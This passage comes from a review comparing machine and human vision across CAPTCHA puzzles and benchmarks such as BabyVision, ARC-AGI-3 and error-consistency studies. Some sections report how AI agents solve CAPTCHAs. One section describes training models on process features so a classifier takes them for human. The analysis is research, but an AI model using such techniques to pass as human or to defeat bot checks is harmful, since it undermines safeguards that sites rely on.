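This can be called weak sight if the question is whether a machine sees as well as a person, because the way a machine takes in video is part of the machine, just as the eye is part of a person's visual system. The distinction between poor input and poor interpretation matters more for predicting how soon machines might catch up. Developers may be able to supply more frames or sharper images fairly quickly, but that will not help a model that cannot interpret them.

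### How long a new puzzle stays hard

Some puzzles that defeat most models become easy within a year. Bingo, one of the *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles, shows a grid of pictures and asks the visitor to swap two of them to complete a line. In May 2025, only two of the nine models solved the one example they saw, and o3 was not among them. In *COGNITION*, published that December, models averaged over 60% on Bingo. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had reported scores of 80% to 90% for leading models, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at 100% on the puzzle about choosing an animal.

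The three studies tested the models in different ways, so the figures do not form an exact trend, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Liu and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. A model can turn the Bingo grid into a list and check each possible swap. Once it recognises the pictures reliably, the rest is a short search, which computers do well.

Puzzles that depend on motion have stayed hard for models longer. One puzzle in the February 2026 collection required recovering a shape from movement, and no model scored more than 5% on it. The September paper tested newer models on different motion puzzles, and they still did little better than guessing. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller now.

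A solver can also learn a new category without a better general model. The solver Salman and Bicakci described in September 2026 typically learned a new kind of object after one or two encounters, and it reached 85.4% accuracy across 16 classes. This makes the wheelbarrow example much weaker, since a switch to wheelbarrows might reduce such a solver's accuracy only briefly. But all 16 classes came from reCAPTCHA's familiar picture grids, and learning to find a tractor in a grid is a much smaller step than learning to follow a path or see a shape in moving dots.

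Improving quickly on a new kind of CAPTCHA is different from handling new kinds as well as people do. Most people can solve a new puzzle the first time they see it. If a model fails a puzzle in May and its successor passes in February, machines have caught up on that puzzle, but they may still fail the next new one at first. The successor may have better general vision, or it may have trained on similar puzzles in the meantime. *Open CaptchaWorld* published its puzzles and code, so the later Bingo scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

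Puzzles that are new when a model is tested avoid this problem, but designers create another if they discard every puzzle that models can solve. A fairer test would choose new puzzles solely because people found them easy, before anyone tried them on a model. *CAPTURE* comes closest because it used puzzles that providers were already using. Its models did well on some and almost completely failed on others. A newer model would need to do about as well as people on nearly all of them before its score on any one could indicate how well it does on the rest.

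## Where machine vision still fails: counting, fine detail and unfamiliar puzzles

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 solved all of their CAPTCHAs that asked it to choose a named animal. A month earlier, another team had asked the same model to find the one drawing that differed in sets of nearly identical drawings, a task most people would not expect to require much better eyesight. The model succeeded less than 10% of the time, while adults succeeded 87.5% of the time.

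The second result comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Several teams have built benchmarks from visual tasks that people find about as easy as a CAPTCHA. The first scores were very low, but many have since risen steeply, so any list of what machines cannot see should include the date it was written.

### Puzzles for children

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to test sight with as little help as possible from language and general knowledge. They chose about 100 pictures of example puzzles from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched online for similar pictures and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture. Two experts then had to agree that the answer was right and that a person could find it mainly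 by looking.

The finished benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 questions of 22 kinds. They involve spotting small differences, following lines, understanding three-dimensional shapes and continuing visual patterns. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them and got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. The table gives the results for some of the simplest tasks.

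| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| Finding the different item | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connecting the ends of lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

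Each kind has only about 18 questions on average, so one question can move a score by five or six points. Most of the gaps between adults and models are far too large for that to matter.

The models did much better on questions that most adults would find hard. Chen and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of illustrated college-level questions. However, a high MMMU score is weaker evidence that a model can see than it seems, because earlier research they cite found that a model could score 42.9% without seeing the pictures.

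The team also gave 20 of the BabyVision puzzles to 80 schoolchildren aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than the average six-year-old. The claim in the paper's abstract that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly" does not fit this result, because they would then have beaten every model.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on ten other tasks, such as reading a clock face and finding the numbers from 1 to 16 in order in a scrambled grid. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 averaged 67.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5. Only three children took part, which is too few to establish what a typical child can do. But it is hard to explain a 28-point gap by supposing that all three were unusually good at these tasks, especially as BabyVision's results are similar.

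BabyVision scores then rose quickly. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it published a comparison with rival models, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces. Without tools, Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.9% and Claude Fable 5 42.5%. In seven months, the gap between the best model and adults had shrunk from 44 points to 12. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have come out since, so the best score today may well be higher.

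Alibaba's figures are totals, so they don't show whether Qwen3.8-Max improved on every kind of puzzle, or whether it now solves most kinds almost perfectly and still fails at some, such as counting blocks.

### Counting

In a typical block-counting question, the solver must count the cubes in a drawing of a stack, inferring the hidden cubes from the ones they support. Adults got all of these questions right in BabyVision, but no leading model got more than about a fifth. Gemini 3 Pro did much better at counting copies of a flat pattern, scoring 61.4%, so its trouble with the cubes probably came more from the hidden ones than from losing count.

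Models also miscount things in plain view when the answer is unusual. One KidVis task is to count body parts in altered pictures, such as a cat with five legs. Wang and colleagues report that models frequently gave the number a normal animal would have. On the group of tasks that includes this one, the children averaged 95.5 and GPT-5 78.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this kind of mistake in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They changed one countable feature in pictures of familiar subjects, including animals, company logos and chessboards. For example, they added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Models that gave the right number for the ordinary pictures were correct on only about 17% of the altered ones.

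Scores on this benchmark have also risen, but unevenly. The next table shows Alibaba's figures beside scores on CountQA, in which models count objects in cluttered, unaltered photographs.

| Model | Ordinary photographs (CountQA) | Altered pictures (*VLMs are biased*) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.0% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 59.8% |
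| Claude Fable 5 | 63.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.3% | 43.8% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so the models' rankings are more informative than their percentages. Qwen3.7-Plus ranked second on ordinary photographs and last on altered pictures. It could evidently count quite well, so its failures on the altered pictures more likely came from relying on what pictures of those subjects usually contain than from weak counting.

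CAPTCHA grids of street photographs show ordinary buses and traffic lights, so knowing what these objects usually look like almost always helps a solver. A model could excel at such grids and still report that every cat has four legs, even when the picture shows a different number.

### Fine detail

In one BabyVision puzzle, a piece is missing from a structure made of hexagons, and the solver chooses the piece that fits the gap. A person can compare the outlines by eye. Gemini 3 Pro described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", then picked the wrong one. The descriptions were reasonable but imprecise, since two different pieces can both have a shoulder.

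Two of the tasks that test fine detail require judging whether items are the same. In the task of finding the different item, adults scored 87.5% and Gemini 56.3%. In the reverse task, finding two identical items among many similar ones, the best model scored 26.5%. Adults scored only 80%, so this is one of the few tasks in the set that people also find somewhat difficult.

Following a line needs a different kind of detail, because one wrong turn at a crossing spoils the answer. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that models lose track of a line when it meets another, but the scores on the two line tasks are too mixed to show that even the models of January 2026 could not follow lines. Gemini scored 83.3% on observing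 lines that cross and 13.2% on connecting their ends, while GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini on the first task and better on the second.

An earlier study, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), used even plainer pictures. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues asked models whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed and which letter in a word was circled. The researchers expected people to get everything right, but four leading models averaged about 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about 78%. The models were almost perfect when the shapes were much farther apart, so they could recognize circles and overlap but made mistakes when the answer depended on a small gap.

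Models have become much better at locating small things in at least one practical setting. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a particular control, such as a button, in a detailed screenshot of professional software. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-5 clicks that landed hundreds of pixels from the target in *COGNITION*'s tests are therefore a poor guide to current models. However, a button is in one respect easier to find than a gap between two circles, because it usually has a label or a familiar symbol.

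### Unfamiliar puzzles

People can often work out the rules of a new kind of puzzle by trying things. The best-known test of this ability is the ARC-AGI series, from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 95.0%, according to OpenAI.

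By then the foundation had replaced the puzzles with games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover, for example, that one game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to pass almost by accident, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To match people, a model must finish the levels without using more actions than they do.

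When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored below 1%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% under the standard conditions.

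The human advantage seems to have disappeared completely in eight months. With the adapted software, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, though the median for each level excludes people who didn't complete it.

But ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of eyesight, and its designers did not intend it as one. They wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception, which is why the games wait for the player to move. People see the game as a picture on a screen, but a program can receive the same information as 4,096 numbers, one for the colour of each cell, with no blurred edges or doubt about where anything is.

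A model can solve the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles without seeing them as images. Developers at Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, ran Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles with their own software and no screenshots. It completed every level and scored 99.95%, compared with 30.16% without that software.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores also has little to do with vision. Under the standard conditions, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The model played the same games under both conditions, so the extra 37 points came from better memory.

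Neither the early scores below 1% nor the recent scores near 100% are therefore good evidence of how well machines see. The recent scores do show that models can now work out unfamiliar rules when given the exact contents of a puzzle. In 2025, poor reasoning was a plausible cause of failures on picture puzzles such as those in *Spatial CAPTCHA*. Given this improvement, a current model that fails a similar puzzle may have more trouble with the picture than with the rules. Researchers could check by giving the model the same puzzle twice, once as an image and once as an exact list of the objects and their positions.

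### Why models make elementary mistakes

#### Cutting the picture into patches

Most vision-language models first divide an image into a grid of small squares, called patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and later layers compare these lists to work out what the whole image contains. A long curve may pass through dozens of patches, so the model has to join the fragments to follow it. Where two curves cross inside one patch, the model may join the wrong fragments.

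Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor results on tracking. GPT-5 scored 48 on tracking tasks, its lowest score for any of the six abilities in KidVis, while the children scored 95.8. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Researchers could do so by shifting the same drawing a few pixels, so that the crossings fall in different places relative to the patches, and checking whether the errors move too.

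Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found evidence that dividing images into patches is at most part of the problem. They trained very simple classifiers on the numerical output of a model's vision component, before the language component had processed it. These classifiers could answer the questions about overlapping shapes, so the necessary information was still there after the image was divided, and the full model failed to use it.

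#### Knowledge that overrides the picture

Reliance on prior knowledge is the best-supported cause, because researchers can test for it by changing one feature of a picture and leaving the rest alone. If a model reports three stripes on both the ordinary Adidas logo and a version with four, its answer comes at least partly from what it knows about Adidas. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, most of the wrong answers were the correct number for the normal version, whereas poor perception alone would produce a wide range of wrong numbers. The difference between Qwen3.7-Plus's two counting scores fits the same explanation.

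Knowledge cannot explain every failure, though. Nobody has a strong expectation about which of three tangled lines leads to the blue bin, or how many cubes are in a stack. Most BabyVision questions are like these, because the test was designed to exclude pictures that call for background knowledge.

#### Putting a visual answer into words

Chen and colleagues blame these failures on a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it. A model can then keep "a red car on a road" but lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. This would explain why Gemini compared shoulders and necks when it needed to compare outlines.

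Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 new puzzles in the style of BabyVision, rewarding it for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved on most groups of tasks, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The team reasons that this sort of training mainly teaches a model to think at greater length in words, which helps little with following a line.

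The detailed results fit this account only loosely. Performance on metro maps, a tracking task, rose from 5.6% to 13.9%. It fell from 40% to 26.7% on rotation patterns, although a rotation is easy to put into words. With so few questions of each kind, some of these changes may be due to chance, as may the small overall fall in tracking.

If the difficulty lies in putting the answer into words, a model that draws its answer should be able to avoid it. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 of the puzzles, requiring them to mark the answer on the picture, for instance by drawing the route through a maze. The best, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, averaged 18.3%. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines, the tasks that seem best suited to drawing. This is evidence against the idea that models see the route but cannot describe it. It isn't decisive, because image generators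 may be weaker at understanding puzzles, and a model that sees the route might still draw it badly.

The bottleneck is also partly a figure of speech, because the numbers from the image patches stay available to a vision-language model while it composes its answer. The model does not have to describe the picture in words and then rely only on that description. Chen and colleagues have identified a real weakness in how models use these numbers, but "lost in translation" may not accurately describe what happens inside them.

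#### Does better vision need a new design?

Both teams concluded that improvement would probably require new designs. Wang and colleagues added that making models larger did little to raise scores. In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, the version with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored slightly lower than the one with 8 billion. Size appeared to help more in BabyVision, where the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% and the two smallest scored 13% to 15%.

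Later models suggest that both conclusions were too pessimistic about existing designs. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision without tools, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Qwen3.6-27B, the previous generation's model of the same size, scored 28.9%. The new model still joins a vision component to a language model and builds on the architecture of the earlier Qwen3.5, so the design apparently did not change radically. The gain most likely came from training, though the model card does not say what changed.

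### What tools change

A person who cannot make out a detail leans closer or traces a line with a finger. Models can do something similar if they have a code interpreter, which lets them write and run short programs while answering. These programs can crop and enlarge part of an image, draw a mark on the image, or measure the colour of every pixel along a line.

Alibaba reported results with and without a code interpreter on four benchmarks, including BabyVision and ZeroBench. ZeroBench has 100 visual questions, which its makers chose because the models of early 2025 could not answer them. The first 20 models they tested all scored zero. The ZeroBench results here are scored more leniently than in that first test, because a model gets five tries at each question.

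| Model | BabyVision, no code | BabyVision, with code | ZeroBench, no code | ZeroBench, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% | 24% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% | 20% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% | 17% | 34% |

Claude Fable 5 more than doubled its BabyVision score and rose from fifth place to second. When using code, it and Qwen3.8-Max came within four points of the adults' score. Qwen reports that the smaller Qwen3.8-27B also gained 20 points.

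To make these gains, Claude Fable 5 must have understood what most of the puzzles required, because otherwise it could not have written useful programs for them. It had failed earlier because it lacked an accurate enough view of the image. Enlarging part of a picture may provide one, since the same small gap then covers more patches. This fits the finding that models do better when shapes are further apart.

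But some programs do much more than magnify. In a maze, a program can start at the entrance and mark every open pixel it can reach until it arrives at the exit. This method is reliable, but it is nothing like looking at a maze. Two models with the same total score might therefore have used their tools in very different ways, one to see the image in more detail and the other to solve the puzzle without relying on sight, and the score would not show the difference.

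Letting a model run code also makes the comparison with people less even, as ARC Prize points out about a version of ARC-AGI-3 in which GPT-6 Astra could do so. The model built small software libraries for individual games, including separate programs for solving the maze, fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools. BabyVision scores with code should be read the same way. The combined score matters to someone who wants a drawing checked, but the score without code, perhaps with plain zooming allowed, is a better guide to whether machines see as well as people.

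ZeroBench is the least solved of these tests. Even with code and five tries, the best model answers about half of the questions. ZeroBench is also the least relevant to CAPTCHAs, because a low score does not mean that a machine has failed at something easy. The questions were chosen for being hard for models, and many would take a person considerable patience.

### What separates the solved tasks from the unsolved ones

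Models do best when they can turn a picture into a few exact symbols without losing anything that matters. A distorted word becomes a string of letters, a CAPTCHA grid becomes nine yes-or-no judgements, and an ARC-AGI game is already supplied as numbers. The rest is reasoning, which current models are very good at. BabyVision's results from January 2026 show some signs of the same division. The leading models did relatively well on patterns that follow a definite rule, scoring up to 70% on rotations, but did badly on stacks of cubes.

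The tasks that stayed hard for longest depend on exact shape or position, or on keeping track of one thing among many similar ones, and are hard to describe briefly. Puzzles made of moving dots are an extreme case, and leading models were still guessing on them in September 2026. A code interpreter can make a hard puzzle easy by turning a shape into a list of coordinates.

This rule has exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro did well on one of the line tasks, which should have been hard for it, but reached only 40% on mirror images, even though mirroring follows as definite a rule as rotation. A task such as counting legs can also look solved until a picture contradicts expectations.

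A serious objection to drawing any such line from benchmark scores is that a benchmark, like a CAPTCHA, is a fixed distribution of questions. If a high score on traffic lights shows only that a model can handle traffic lights, then 82% on BabyVision shows only that it can handle puzzles like those in BabyVision. The questions have been public since January, and developers who want a better score can collect thousands of similar ones.

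When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. It is very unlikely to have guessed them, so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. The foundation believes that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that later ones were no longer really new to the models.

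Practice may not fully explain the BabyVision gains. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,400 puzzles of the same style, its score rose by less than five points, although a big developer could use far more data and a stronger model. Qwen3.8-Max also beat Qwen3.7-Plus on several unrelated tests, scoring 88.3% against 36.6% on the altered pictures, for example, and 82.4% against 77.0% on counting in ordinary photographs. A general improvement in vision would explain all these gains together, though developers could have prepared for each test separately.

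The objection applies to failures as well. Drawings of stacked cubes and tangled lines are a tiny part of what people look at, and a model that does badly on them may still be good at noticing a cyclist. BabyVision can show that a model does not yet see as well as people in every respect, but not how much of ordinary seeing the missing ability affects.

The ARC Prize Foundation has gone furthest in trying to escape the problem. It keeps some of its games private and checks that they differ from one another. It considers two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from games outside the public set, so it is better evidence of handling new rules than a score on published questions would be. The rules vary a great deal between games, but the kind of picture hardly changes, because every game uses a grid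 of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player moves.

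## Whether equal scores mean similar seeing

Even if a model matched people on BabyVision, CountQA and every kind of CAPTCHA, its scores would not show whether it worked the way people do, which is what process parity requires. To find out, researchers compare how people and machines behave while they work and which questions each gets wrong. Most of the models they have tested differ from people in both respects, but a few recent ones misjudge much the same images as people do on at least one task.

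### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular situation. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with babies, who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, so they apparently know something about gravity that their everyday behaviour doesn't reveal.

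A performance gap can therefore come from the test conditions, as when an AI agent picks the right CAPTCHA squares but runs out of time. Equal scores don't prove equal competence either, just as a single trip to the station can't show whether a tourist knows the city as well as a taxi driver.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. A difference that remains after these changes is more likely to be deep. For instance, chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests his vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

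### How people and agents solve the same CAPTCHA

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave the same 30 short tasks to people and AI agents. They recruited 100 people online and excluded three because of technical problems, leaving 97. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the full set 50 times each.

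One of the tasks was a CAPTCHA, shown either as a grid of separate pictures or as a single picture cut into squares. Most of the others came from psychology, such as remembering a string of digits, judging whether a rotated shape is the same as another or its mirror image, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

People and agents did about equally well on the CAPTCHAs. Rmus and colleagues report t(98) = −0.29, p = 0.77. The t value is the gap between the two average scores divided by the amount such a gap typically varies by chance, so this gap was less than a third of that amount. If people and agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 77% of the time. The 98 reflects how many results went into the calculation. It is puzzling because the usual comparison of 97 people with 150 agent runs would give 245, and the paper does not explain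 the difference.

However, according to Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, a summary by three of the researchers, people and agents differed in how sequentially they clicked the squares, how often they changed direction and how they overselected, or clicked too many squares.

The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a program called a classifier to tell people from agents. They did this once with only the score, such as the share of correct answers, and once with what they call process features, such as the order of clicks.

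The classifier's AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen person's run as more human than a randomly chosen agent's run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On the 13 tasks with matched scores, the mean AUC was 0.55 when the classifier used only scores and 0.88 when it used process features.

The 0.55 is expected, because scores did not separate people from agents on these 13 tasks. The main finding is the 0.88, which is close to the 0.87 on the other 17 tasks. Agents that scored like people were therefore just as easy to recognise by their behaviour as agents that did not. Rmus and colleagues call this approach a Process Turing Test, because it tests how a machine produces its answers, whereas the judge in Turing's test sees only the answers.

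It is less clear how much the result shows about sight. On each trial, the agents received a screenshot and replied with an instruction, such as the number of a square, and other software did the clicking. A model that replies with numbers may work through the grid from top left to bottom right, whereas a person may start with the bus they notice first. That difference could come entirely from how each has to answer, even if both recognise buses in the same way. Researchers could check this by giving people the same screenshots and having them type the numbers of the squares. Comparing which squares people and agents get wrong would test vision more directly.

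Some of the process features are themselves scores. For the ink-colour task, they include separate accuracy scores for words that match their ink and words that don't. For a task that involves predicting the next item in a sequence, they include accuracy at each of five difficulty levels. Part of the 0.88 may therefore come from differences in ability that the total score averages out. Many of the tasks also test memory, decisions or planning, which have little to do with vision.

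Fifty runs of one model probably resemble each other more than 50 people do, so the classifier may have learned how three particular models behave. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Three of the four authors work on Roundtable's human-verification system and so have a commercial interest in finding a lasting difference between people and machines. That interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment with current agents.

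### Training a model to behave like a person

Rmus and colleagues also tried to remove the difference they had found. They used three tasks that can be done in text, so this part of the study is not direct evidence about vision, but it does show how easily a machine can imitate the signs of a human process. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player repeatedly chooses among four decks of cards, some riskier than others. In the second task, the player works out a hidden card-sorting rule that changes without warning. In the third, the player pays to uncover numbers before deciding which of two rows has the higher values.

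They began with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million choices by people in over 160 psychology experiments. A classifier labeled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with 7.6% of GPT-5's and none of Gemini's or Claude's.

Rmus and colleagues then trained five other models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Action training taught a model to predict each choice a person made. Process training added a penalty whenever the model's overall pattern of behaviour differed from the human average:

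penalty = sum over all features of *w* × ((model's value − human average) / human standard deviation)²

The weight *w* lets the researchers make some features count more than others. One feature is "stickiness", the tendency to choose the same deck again. Suppose people repeat their last choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that repeats its choice 60% of the time is two standard deviations away, so with a weight of 1 its penalty is 4. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty.

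The table gives the share of runs that the classifier took for human, averaged over the five model sizes.

| Training | Judged on the features used in training | Judged on other features of the same task | Judged on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action training | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Process training | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The largest model reached 90.5% after process training, so it had become very hard to tell from a person on the features it had practised. On a different task, shown in the last column, it scored 20%, not much better than the 3% to 18% that the same models scored with neither kind of training.

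Rmus and colleagues conclude that matching a known set of features does not make a model more human-like in general. That seems right, and it also limits what their own method can establish, because a solver that clicked through a CAPTCHA in exactly the order a human would might have learned only the order.

Centaur has a similar weakness. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which other researchers removed a task's instructions or made them misleading. Centaur often still matched the choices of people who had been given the proper instructions. A person given misleading instructions would presumably choose differently, so Centaur cannot have been relying on the instructions as people do.

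### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Two observers who use the same method should find the same images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. They show both observers the same images and count how often the two agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Observers with high scores will agree often just by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

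κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result, κ (kappa), is 1 if the observers make their mistakes on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose a person and a program each get 90% of 200 images right, so each makes 20 mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. If they actually agree on 85% of the images, then

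κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Agreement of 85% sounds impressive, but it means that they share only five of their 20 mistakes, where chance alone would give two.

A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can produce the same result. Two computer programs, for example, can sort a list into the same order by quite different steps. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) discusses a neural network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture that seems to move. In people, the illusion depends on blinks or small eye movements, and the network had neither.

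κ also takes no account of which wrong answer an observer gives, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person takes a picture of a bear for a dog and a program takes it for an oven, κ treats them as agreeing.

#### From 2020 to 2026

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the test images combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. On these images, the average κ between people was 0.331, but the κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was only 0.068. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were, even when the networks had different designs.

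The team also tested CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system and led a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its κ with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Borrowing a design from the brain evidently does not guarantee human-like mistakes. This is another reason to be cautious about Vicarious's case for its CAPTCHA solver, which rested partly on such borrowing.

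Later models came closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models trained on huge collections of web images, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models.

The newest measurements come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, each showing one of 16 kinds of object, such as a bear, a bottle or a truck. It compared the models' answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models named more silhouettes correctly than the average person did, but only four matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. The table shows those four and three others.

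| Observer | Correct answers | κ with people | Same answer as most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 71.3% |

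The last column supplies some of what κ leaves out by showing how often a model gave the most common human answer, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer on 65 silhouettes and the correct one on 62, so it made the most common human mistake on at least three. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 66 but gave the most common human answer on only 57, so on at least nine it was right where the most common human answer was wrong.

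Claude Sonnet 5 did very well on reCAPTCHA's nine-picture puzzles, but only one of the 23 commercial models that Athreya and Malladi tested had a lower κ. Its success on the CAPTCHA evidently did not mean that it errs where people do. κ also does not rise steadily with newer versions, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a much higher κ than Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

With only 80 images, small differences between models mean little. Athreya and Malladi describe the top results as parity with people and do not claim that any model is more consistent with people than people are with each other. Consistency between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

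The test may also make the models look better than they are. In 2020, networks already came closer to people on silhouettes than on other kinds of altered image, and the new study did not repeat the harder test with mixed shapes and surfaces. The silhouettes and the people's answers have been public for years, so they could be in a large model's training data. The people also saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, which makes the comparison of accuracy unfair.

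### Right answers from the wrong cues

A machine can learn any cue that accompanies the right answer in its training examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning when the cue is not the one they intended. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a commentary on claims of human-level AI, describes a system for identifying skin cancer in photographs that used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

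Most shortcuts are harder to spot. Funke and colleagues drew an outline made of three to nine straight lines and surrounded it with shorter distracting lines. The task was to tell whether the outline was closed or had a gap. People were right 88.4% of the time, and a version of ResNet-50 that the team had trained on such drawings was right 99.95% of the time. People are thought to solve this task by following the outline as a whole, but the network's score doesn't show whether it did the same.

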